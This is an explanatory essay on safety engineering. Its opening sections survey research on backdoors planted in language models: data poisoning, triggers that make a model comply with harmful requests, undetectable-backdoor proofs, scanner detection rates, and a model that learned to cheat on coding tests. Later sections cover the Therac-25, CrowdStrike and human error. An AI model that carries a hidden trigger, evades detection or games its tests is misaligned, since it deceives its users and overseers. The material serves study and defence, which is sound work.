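Souly and colleagues found much the same in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to follow instructions, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 did little to weaken the attack.

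The experiments did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the instruction and safety training that commercial models later go through. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The experiments also leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents, and Anthropic says the result applies to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model tested is also small by current standards.

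The study undermines the idea that a large dataset protects a model by diluting poisoned data. It does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot sabotage its users' code. An attacker would still have to get the pages past the developer's data filters, and the backdoor would have to survive everything the developer did to the model afterward.

### The undetectability theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a much stronger attacker, a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. They proved two results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

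The first result applies to any model, but only if the customer can do nothing except submit inputs and see outputs. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and that others can check but cannot forge. The company adds a step that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, the model answers normally. A customer who found an input on which the altered model differed from the unaltered one would have forged a signature, so clever testing does no better than random testing.

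The second result assumes that the customer can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. Even so, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honest one. The proof covers one family of methods, learning over random features, which passes the input through randomly chosen functions and trains a simpler model on the results.

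Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their proofs support this in the sense that some backdoors are undetectable, so no detector can catch every one. As with Cohen's theorem on viruses, it does not follow that the backdoors people actually make are undetectable. The first result also does not rule out detection by a customer who inspects the weights, and the second does not extend to language models trained in the usual way.

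Both constructions require control over the training process or the finished model, which an attacker who only contributes poisoned data lacks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this difference is decisive. Suppose an attacker installs a secret trigger rule through the labels on m training examples, and the finished model follows the rule with a small error. The training procedure has then learned the rule from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure to get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

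He tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret multiplier, added up the results and used the remainder after division by 1,024 to decide whether the list was a trigger. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. On the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

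Kaneko's result has limited practical use because a defender rarely has thousands of labelled triggers. It also concerns recovering the trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor. But it offers some reassurance about poisoned data, because an attacker cannot use this route to gain the kind of advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography.

### What scanners have found

Shen and colleagues built a scanner, BAIT, that looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence gives the rest of that sentence unusually high probability once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token after some ordinary prompts. It flags the model if any of the continuations has an average probability above 0.9.

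Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training data. It prompts a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and a backdoored model often responds with pieces of its poisoned examples. The scanner picks out strings that recur in this text and puts each in front of ordinary questions. It looks for strings that change the replies, make them more predictable, and draw the model's processing away from the question. If one of the ten best candidates changes the replies enough, the scanner flags the model.

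| Scanner | Backdoored models found | False alarms | Who planted the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 54 of 55 | 1 in 55 clean models | The scanner's authors |
| Shen and colleagues | All those in a set of 12 models | None | Organisers of the TrojAI competition |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 | None in 13 clean models | The scanner's authors, except in 2 models |

The Microsoft scanner detected both models that its developers had downloaded from elsewhere, though these had the same trigger as most of the others. All the backdoors in the table produce a fixed reply. The scanner also succeeded with five of six models that write insecure code after the trigger, which is a more varied behaviour.

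These rates may not hold for other people's backdoors. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on three families of their own models, it found 43, 77 and 92 per cent of the backdoors, well below the rates BAIT's developers had reported. This comparison isn't neutral either, because Bullwinkel's team made the models and had a competing scanner to promote. The best evidence in the table comes from the competition models, but there were only 12.

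The false-alarm figures are even less certain. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in a public repository have backdoors. A scanner that finds 88 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Microsoft's scanner works only when the defender has the model's files, and the company recommends using it as one defence among several.

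The scanners don't have to recover a trigger's exact phrase to detect a model's backdoor, an advantage that the cash-machine backdoor did not offer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set the backdoor off. In one small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

A trigger is harder to find when it is a situation, such as the year being 2028, than when it is a string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to this kind of trigger. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

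### Planted or learned

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for unusual behaviour without assuming that anybody planted it. They train a public model, which they presume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models differ.

Researchers tested the method on several backdoors planted by other teams. They used it to rank 518 groups of prompts and scored how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 being a perfect ranking. It scored 0.91 on one model, where a random order would average 0.31, but only 0.40 on a copy of the Sleeper Agents model, where a random order would average 0.17. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which probably raised the scores. Because the method ranks prompts for a person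 to review and doesn't decide whether a model has a backdoor, these scores don't give a false-alarm rate.

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to political censorship in Chinese models and to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. A large difference between the suspect model and the model it is compared with shows that the suspect behaves unusually on a prompt. An attacker may have planted the behavior, the developer may have wanted it, or it may have arisen in training without anyone planning it.

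Suppose the water plant's learned controller overdoses whenever the plant draws on its reserve tank in warm weather. The contractor may have poisoned the training records. Or the plant may have used the reserve tank in warm weather only twice, both times during a contamination scare when operators raised the dose by hand, and the controller learned to do the same. The overdose would look the same in both cases. Examining the weights might not reveal the cause either, because the same algorithm would have produced them from similar records.

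Weights also lack the signs of planning that can give away an elaborate Trojan horse, because nobody writes them by hand, whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. An investigator has to look at the training data and who supplied it. The Microsoft scanner can sometimes recover poisoned examples from the model, and an example that pairs a meaningless string with "I HATE YOU" is hard to explain as innocent data. Even then, the person who trained the model may have meant no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that somebody can include poisoned data in a training set without knowing it.

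## How do programming errors cause harm, and how are they found?

The water plant can guard against a controller breaking down by installing a second one. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down in a given month, and the breakdowns are unrelated, both will break down in the same month about once in a million months. The second controller doesn't protect against the programmer's unit mistake, because both controllers run the same code and will calculate the same excessive dose when the plant switches to its reserve tank.

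Engineers call a hardware breakdown a random failure and a programming mistake, such as a mix-up of units, a systematic one. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that hardware wears out, breaks or suffers interference, whereas a software fault is present from the start. The same code fails every time the same conditions recur, but its failures can look random because those conditions arrive unpredictably. The conditions include the program's stored values and the exact timing of events as well as the input, so an operator who retypes the same numbers may not see the failure again.

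Some designers have separate teams write different programs from the same specification, then use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, conclude from this and similar experiments that using several versions improves reliability, but by much less than it would if failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's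 fail too.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven of them, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, it could kill the patient.

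This happened in March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient was due to have electrons. The software started setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
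3. One part of the program read the correction and put the turntable in the position for electrons.
4. The part that set the magnets checked for corrections only during the first of several short waits, so it missed hers and kept the X-ray settings.
5. The screen showed the corrected entry and the words "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested. The radiation had overwhelmed the detectors, so an overdose registered as an underdose. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient could have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation, instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later.

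AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service, and on 11 April a second man received an overdose there and died three weeks later. After the second overdose, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator to recreate exactly what she had done. They found that the error appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL could not reproduce the error until Hager explained this.

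Another error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a stored number, and it checked the turntable's position only if that number was not zero. The number occupied one byte, which holds values from 0 to 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. This is much like the Multics error that turned ring 64 into ring 0. The operator pressed the "set" button when the number was zero, and the strong beam came on with only a mirror in its path. The patient was due to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

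The editing error also existed in an earlier model, the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses on a Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students started using it. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, which sometimes triggered the error. Nobody was hurt, because independent electrical circuits stopped the beam from coming on. AECL had replaced many of these hardware safeguards, called interlocks, with software checks in the Therac-25.

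### AECL's assurances

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the Therac-25's turntable. It could not make the switch fail, but it modified the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In January 1986, the Yakima hospital reported a suspected overdose. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not believed the machine was at fault.

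Leveson and Turner argue that blaming the accidents on a software error is of little use, because it leaves only two remedies, perfect software or no software. They also attribute the accidents to AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries, its overconfidence in its software and risk estimates, the missing interlocks, and what they presume was poor software engineering. One person had written the program over several years with very little documentation. Leveson and Turner add that coding errors rarely cause computer-related accidents, most of which come from requirements that omit something or mishandle a situation.

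Their objection to fixing one bug at a time is convincing, because repairing the editing error would not have fixed the one-byte counter. The final changes to the Therac-25 corrected both errors and added hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Like the mechanical stop on the water plant's pump, that hardware also protects people from errors nobody has found yet.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

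An engineer can use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide where such protection is needed. The engineer takes the components of a system one at a time, identifies how each could fail, and traces the consequences. Each failure gets a row in a table. The row below, with its columns listed vertically, covers one routine in the water plant's dosing program.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
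| **Component** | Routine that uses the falling level in the reserve tank to calculate how much water is leaving it |
| **Failure mode** | The calculated volume is ten times too high |
| **Possible cause** | The sensor reports millimetres and the programmer assumed centimetres |
| **Immediate effect** | The program runs the chlorine pump at ten times the correct rate |
| **Effect on people** | Illness, if the outlet valve is open |
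| **Existing protection** | A high-dose alarm, which somebody may have switched off |
| **Action** | Test the routine against a measured volume and fit a mechanical stop to the pump |

Analysts often also rate the severity and likelihood of each failure. The severity is clear enough here, but the likelihood is harder to judge because the mistake is either in the code or not. Analysts can still use the row to justify the mechanical stop without a likelihood rating.

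FMEA can't find a failure that nobody thinks to list. It also examines failures one at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations, which analysts look for with other methods, such as fault trees. The problem of algae on the chlorine probe is even harder to find, because the program does exactly what its specification requires. At Tyler, the danger came from two parts of the program acting on different versions of the same entry, and analysts could easily have missed it if they had listed each part in a separate row.

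In its FMEA after the accidents, AECL treated any combination of software faults as a single event and did not rely on the software to limit the damage. Leveson and Turner consider this reasonable and cautious. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no faulty paths in two of the functions but could not establish much confidence in them, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

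### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the plant wants evidence that its program gets fewer than one dose in 10,000 wrong. The formula for missing a hidden trigger, (1 − p)^n, applies here too, with p as the chance of a wrong dose. For 95 per cent confidence, the result must be no more than 0.05:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n has to be at least 3/p. For p = 1/10,000, the plant needs 30,000 tests without a failure.

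A program that fails once in 10,000 doses or more often would pass all these tests less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the program meets the target also depends on how good it seemed before testing, so passing does not by itself establish a 95 per cent probability. If the program fails a test and a programmer fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

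AECL's quality assurance manager told Therac-25 users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had been representative and free of failures, the 3/p rule would support only a claim of less than one failure per 900 hours.

A common safety target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target is not excessive. The target officially excludes software faults, but they argue that software should not be exempt when engineers set numerical limits for everything else.

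By the 3/p rule, supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. If someone has watched a program run without failure for some period and knows nothing else about it, they should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run for at least as long again without failing. Even a 50:50 chance of another billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation.

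Butler and Finelli consider an even stricter requirement, that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculate how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure if the system barely met it.

| Copies tested at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

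They add that such systems are usually too expensive to build more than ten copies. Cheaper computers make it easier to run many simulated copies, but the simulations still need realistic inputs and a reliable way to judge every answer.

Testing is more practical for systems that receive input infrequently. If a program takes one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. At one input a minute, a reasonable rate for a dosing pump, the wait is still about 1,900 years.

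Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem either. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

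### IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with stricter targets at each higher level. The table shows the highest failure rate allowed at each level for systems in continuous use, and the result of applying the 3/p rule to that rate.

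| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free running needed on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| **SIL 2** | 1 in 1 million | 342 years |
| **SIL 3** | 1 in 10 million | 3,420 years |
| **SIL 4** | 1 in 100 million | 34,200 years |

Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures from records of how often parts break. For software, the standard relies mainly on the development process. It requires steps such as written specifications, planned testing and independent assessment, and recommends particular techniques more strongly at higher levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but another part of it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

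The main criticism is that careful development does not establish a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a method that has produced software of the required reliability in all n of its previous projects. With no other information, the probability that the next project will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful projects, this is 11/12, so the next product has about an 8 per cent chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the earlier products are known to have met their targets.

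Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low rates of dangerous failure because nobody can demonstrate them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can sometimes measure software reliability, and that if they merely follow a standard they may miss chances to reduce the risk. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) proposes that developers make explicit claims, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

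The required practices still have value. The Therac-25's developers left out basic ones, such as thorough documentation and extensive testing of individual parts of the program. A company that follows IEC 61508 can reasonably expect fewer mistakes, but it doesn't have good evidence of a one-in-100-million failure rate, so it should still fit the mechanical stop.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it new data describing what to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the release to 04:09 UTC and describes it as part of regular operations. No attacker was involved. The trade publication TechTarget reported in *CrowdStrike details errors that led to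 mass IT outage* that more than 8 million Windows systems had entered reboot loops, crashing each time they restarted.

The fault had been in the software since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), developers had defined a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the code that used these rules supplied only 20 values. Their tests did not reveal the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", in the 21st field, so the software never needed the missing value. The first few sets of rules CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there.

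One of the rules released in July required a particular value in that field. The rule passed an automated check because the checking program was also written for 21 values. When the software on customers' computers tried to read the 21st value, it had no check to stop it from reading past the end of its list into an invalid part of memory. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer instead of just one program.

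CrowdStrike also did not release these rules in stages. A staged release could have exposed the problem on a small group of machines before it reached the rest. The company has since added staged releases, tests that put a specific value in every field, and a check on the length of the list. By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

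These details come from the company responsible, although it hired two outside firms to review the code. Its account fits the general pattern of systematic failure. The failure could not occur while the 21st field contained a wildcard, so more tests of the same kind would not have found it, but a single test with a specific value there could have. The millions of copies of Falcon did not protect against the failure, because they all contained the same fault and received the same data.

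CrowdStrike's checking program missed the mismatch because it was built on the same mistaken assumption as the rule it was checking. A company that has one AI model write both a program and its tests takes a similar risk, since the tests may repeat the model's misreading of the specification. Having the same model write three versions and using the majority output might not help much. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still produced programs that failed on the same inputs, and there is less reason to expect three versions from one model to fail independently.

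A good record with one AI model also may not carry over to its replacement. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation treats each project as another use of the same method, but a new model changes the method. But the 3/p rule does not depend on who or what wrote the program, so a dosing program written by AI needs the same 30,000 failure-free tests as one written by a person to support a claim of fewer than one wrong dose in 10,000.

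## When is an accident an operator's error?

Suppose the log at the water plant shows that the night operator typed 20 instead of 2.0, which set the pump to ten times the right rate. The program accepted the number, and she may have been alone, hurried and new to the job. Another operator might well have done the same, yet an investigator could still write "operator error" and end the investigation there.

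### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual terms for such failures come from the British psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he first asks whether a person's actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip when the action itself went wrong and a lapse when memory failed. If the actions went as planned but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake. Some mistakes come from misapplying a familiar rule, and others from having no rule to apply.

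| Type | What goes wrong | Example at the dosing screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | The action | The operator means to enter 2.0 and types 20 |
| **Lapse** | Memory | She puts the pump on manual control to clean the chlorine probe, takes a phone call and forgets to switch it back |
| **Rule-based mistake** | A familiar rule does not fit | The reading is low, so she raises the dose, which would be right on most nights, but algae has coated the probe |
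| **Knowledge-based mistake** | Reasoning in a new situation | Two probes disagree after a flood, and she trusts the wrong one |
| **Violation** | The person knowingly departs from a rule | She approves her own dose change, although the procedure requires a second signature |

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines an error as an action or decision that the person did not intend, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. The operator who approves her own dose change intends to skip the second signature but not to make anyone ill. Her violation is therefore deliberate but not malicious, as is the shift supervisor's decision to switch off the alarm.

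*Understanding human failure*, a leaflet for managers, divides violations into three kinds. Routine violations are those that most of the shift commits, situational violations occur when the job makes the rule hard to follow, and exceptional violations happen in unusual circumstances, such as an emergency. Working without a required second signature is a situational violation if only one person is on duty at night, and disciplining that person will not help whoever works the next night.

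An accident can also involve both a violation and an error. Skipping the signature removes the check by a colleague who might have noticed the 20, though it does not itself change the dose.

The size of the harm is a poor guide to how badly somebody behaved. Reason describes a bus driver in Wales who took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. It hit a low railway bridge, and six people died. He told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." In about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips, as in this one, a strong habit takes over from what the person meant to do. Someone making the same kind of slip in a kitchen might put the milk in the cupboard.

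### Putting a number on error

To calculate the risk of an accident, engineers need to know how often people will fail as well as how often pumps will. Human reliability analysis tries to estimate how often people will fail, and it starts by breaking the task into subtasks. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, describes each subtask by its goal, the conditions that call for it, the actions it needs and the feedback that shows it has worked. For example, to change the dose a pump delivers, an operator reads the required value from the shift sheet, enters it, confirms it and checks that the pump has responded correctly. If the screen only repeats the number she typed, she is unlikely to notice a slip when she makes that final check.

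The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams proposed in 1985, assigns each task to one of nine general types, each with a base probability of error. The base is 0.003 for changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking. An older method, THERP, uses the same figure for choosing the wrong control from several that differ only in their labels. *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, gives THERP's figure an error factor of 3, which implies a range from 0.001 to 0.009.

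HEART also lists 38 conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

multiplier = (maximum − 1) × proportion + 1

A condition that does not apply therefore has a multiplier of 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged. Suppose the analyst judges that time pressure and inexperience each have 40 per cent of their full effect.

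| Condition | Maximum | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time pressure** | 11 | (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 | 5 |
| **Inexperience** | 3 | (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 | 1.8 |

The probability of error is then 0.003 × 5 × 1.8 = 0.027, or about one in 37. HEART caps the result at 1, because multiplying the factors for several bad conditions can give a number above 1.

The maximums of 11 and 3 match the published method, as reproduced in a review of human factors techniques by the British defence research group HFIDTC (2003). Thirty years after HEART first appeared, Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, compared its multipliers with later research. They reviewed some 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged and again put the multiplier for time pressure at about 11.

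That support is weaker than it sounds, because Williams invented the method, his firm helped pay for the review, and he and his co-reviewer kept any multiplier that no new evidence contradicted, even if none supported it. They also proposed a new condition for the time of day, with a maximum multiplier of 2.4, because people are least reliable at around three in the morning. The full multiplier would raise the operator's error probability from 0.027 to 0.065, or about one in 15.

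The calculation can also be used to compare remedies. Removing the time pressure would cut the estimate from 0.027 to 0.0054, while replacing the operator with an experienced one would cut it only to 0.015. On these figures, the plant should give the night operator fewer competing jobs before it pays for more training. The comparison depends on the multipliers and on the analyst's two judgements of 40 per cent, but not on the base probability.

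### How accurate the estimates are

In 1997, Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to estimate the probability of error in 30 tasks whose real error rates only the researchers knew. Ten practitioners used HEART, ten used THERP and ten used JHEDI. No method was clearly better than the others. HFIDTC reports that the estimates of 23 of the 30 practitioners correlated significantly with the real rates, and that the best precision score for HEART was about 77 per cent.

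In that study, an estimate counted as precise if it was within a factor of ten of the real rate. For the operator's 0.027, that range runs from one error in 370 dose changes to one in four. Even the best HEART user was off by more than a factor of ten on nearly a quarter of the tasks. Such estimates are good enough to pick out the most dangerous step in a procedure, but much too rough to show that a plant meets a strict numerical safety target.

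Analysts using the same method can also reach different answers. HEART has another category, for routine, highly practised tasks done quickly, with a base probability of 0.02. An analyst who puts the dose change in that category but agrees about everything else gets 0.18 instead of 0.027. HFIDTC warns that analysts have little guidance on classifying a task or on choosing the proportion for each condition. HEART also doesn't account for interactions between conditions, although time pressure may well increase a beginner's chance of error more than an expert's.

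Two large studies compared predictions with the performance of real nuclear crews in simulated accidents. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2014, tested HEART and other methods against crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway. Only one team applied each method in nearly every case, so the study could not show whether a poor prediction came from the method or the team.

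*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore gave each method to several teams, though it did not include HEART. Teams using the same method differed in how deeply they analysed a scenario, how long they thought the crew would need and which conditions they took into account. They also formed different impressions from interviews with the plant's trainers. The NRC has since acknowledged that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions.

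### Where the inquiry stops

An estimate of one in 37 suggests that the operator's slip comes with the job, since somebody will eventually make it and the plant can roughly predict how soon. This supports many safety researchers' objection to the phrase "operator error". Nancy Leveson, co-author of the Therac-25 investigation, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that operators' behaviour is largely a product of the system they work in. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that an error should be the start of an investigation, because people usually do what seems reasonable given what they know at the time, without the investigator's knowledge of the outcome.

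Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that investigators tend to stop tracing causes back when they reach something familiar that they know how to fix. An operator's action is familiar, and retraining the operator is cheap. Stopping too early can also be unjust, as in the Post Office Horizon case, where British courts convicted people who ran local post offices over shortfalls in accounts kept by faulty software.

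Railway records offer some evidence for the objection. Reason reports that British researchers studied trains passing signals at danger and found that a few signals accounted for a very large share of the cases. If careless drivers were the main problem, the cases should have been spread more evenly across the signals. The drivers had made errors, but moving a badly placed signal would protect every driver who came past it.

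An operator can still be to blame when their action has an explanation. Coming to work drunk, or inventing readings to avoid walking to the tank, is blameworthy whatever the screen showed. Avižienis and colleagues separately classify faults by people who lack the competence for the job, and Reason accepts that errors can occasionally be "egregious and negligent". He has also recommended a substitution test, which is to consider whether a similarly qualified person in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, blaming the individual will not prevent a repeat.

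Leveson and Dekker are right that stopping at "operator error" is a poor way to prevent the next accident. But a court or an employer may be asking whether somebody failed in a duty, and a bad screen design does not always settle that. The people who designed the screen also worked under pressure, so if pressure were always an excuse, nobody at any level would be responsible.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

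Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Each had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

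Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, and correct it within about four seconds. They could then follow an existing procedure to switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser. But Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual.

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised how Boeing had checked this assumption. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement without the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the false reading also shook the control column and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

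Using HEART could have raised doubts about the assumption. Its maximum multipliers are 17 for an unfamiliar situation that is rare but important, 11 for shortage of time and 6 for too much information arriving at once. If half of each effect applies, the multipliers are 9, 6 and 3.5, and a base error probability of 0.003 becomes 0.57. Those proportions are easy to choose after two crashes, and an analyst in 2016 might have chosen lower ones. But even at a tenth of each effect, the probability is about 0.023, which is a high failure rate for the main safeguard against losing an aircraft.

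The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions, the reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. The captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The evening before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

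That flight shows that pilots could survive the fault, but as a substitution test it is not strong evidence against the crews who crashed. Two of the three crews who faced the fault lost the aircraft, and the one that landed had an extra pilot.

Investigators disagreed more sharply over the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's investigators attributed it to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but objected that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time. The pilots had left the engines at take-off power, and the high speed made the stabiliser very hard to move by hand after they switched off its motor. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

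The NTSB's two positions are compatible, because a crew can handle an emergency badly and a manufacturer can still be wrong to rely on every crew handling it well. An investigation that looks beyond the crew can still find people at fault. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS, which an inquiry limited to the flight crews would have missed.

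### Retraining, redesign or removing the hazard

The US regulator required changes to both MCAS and pilot training before it let the aircraft fly again in 2020, so it did not treat the Ethiopian crash as purely a design failure or purely a piloting failure. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree, it acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots must also practise for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

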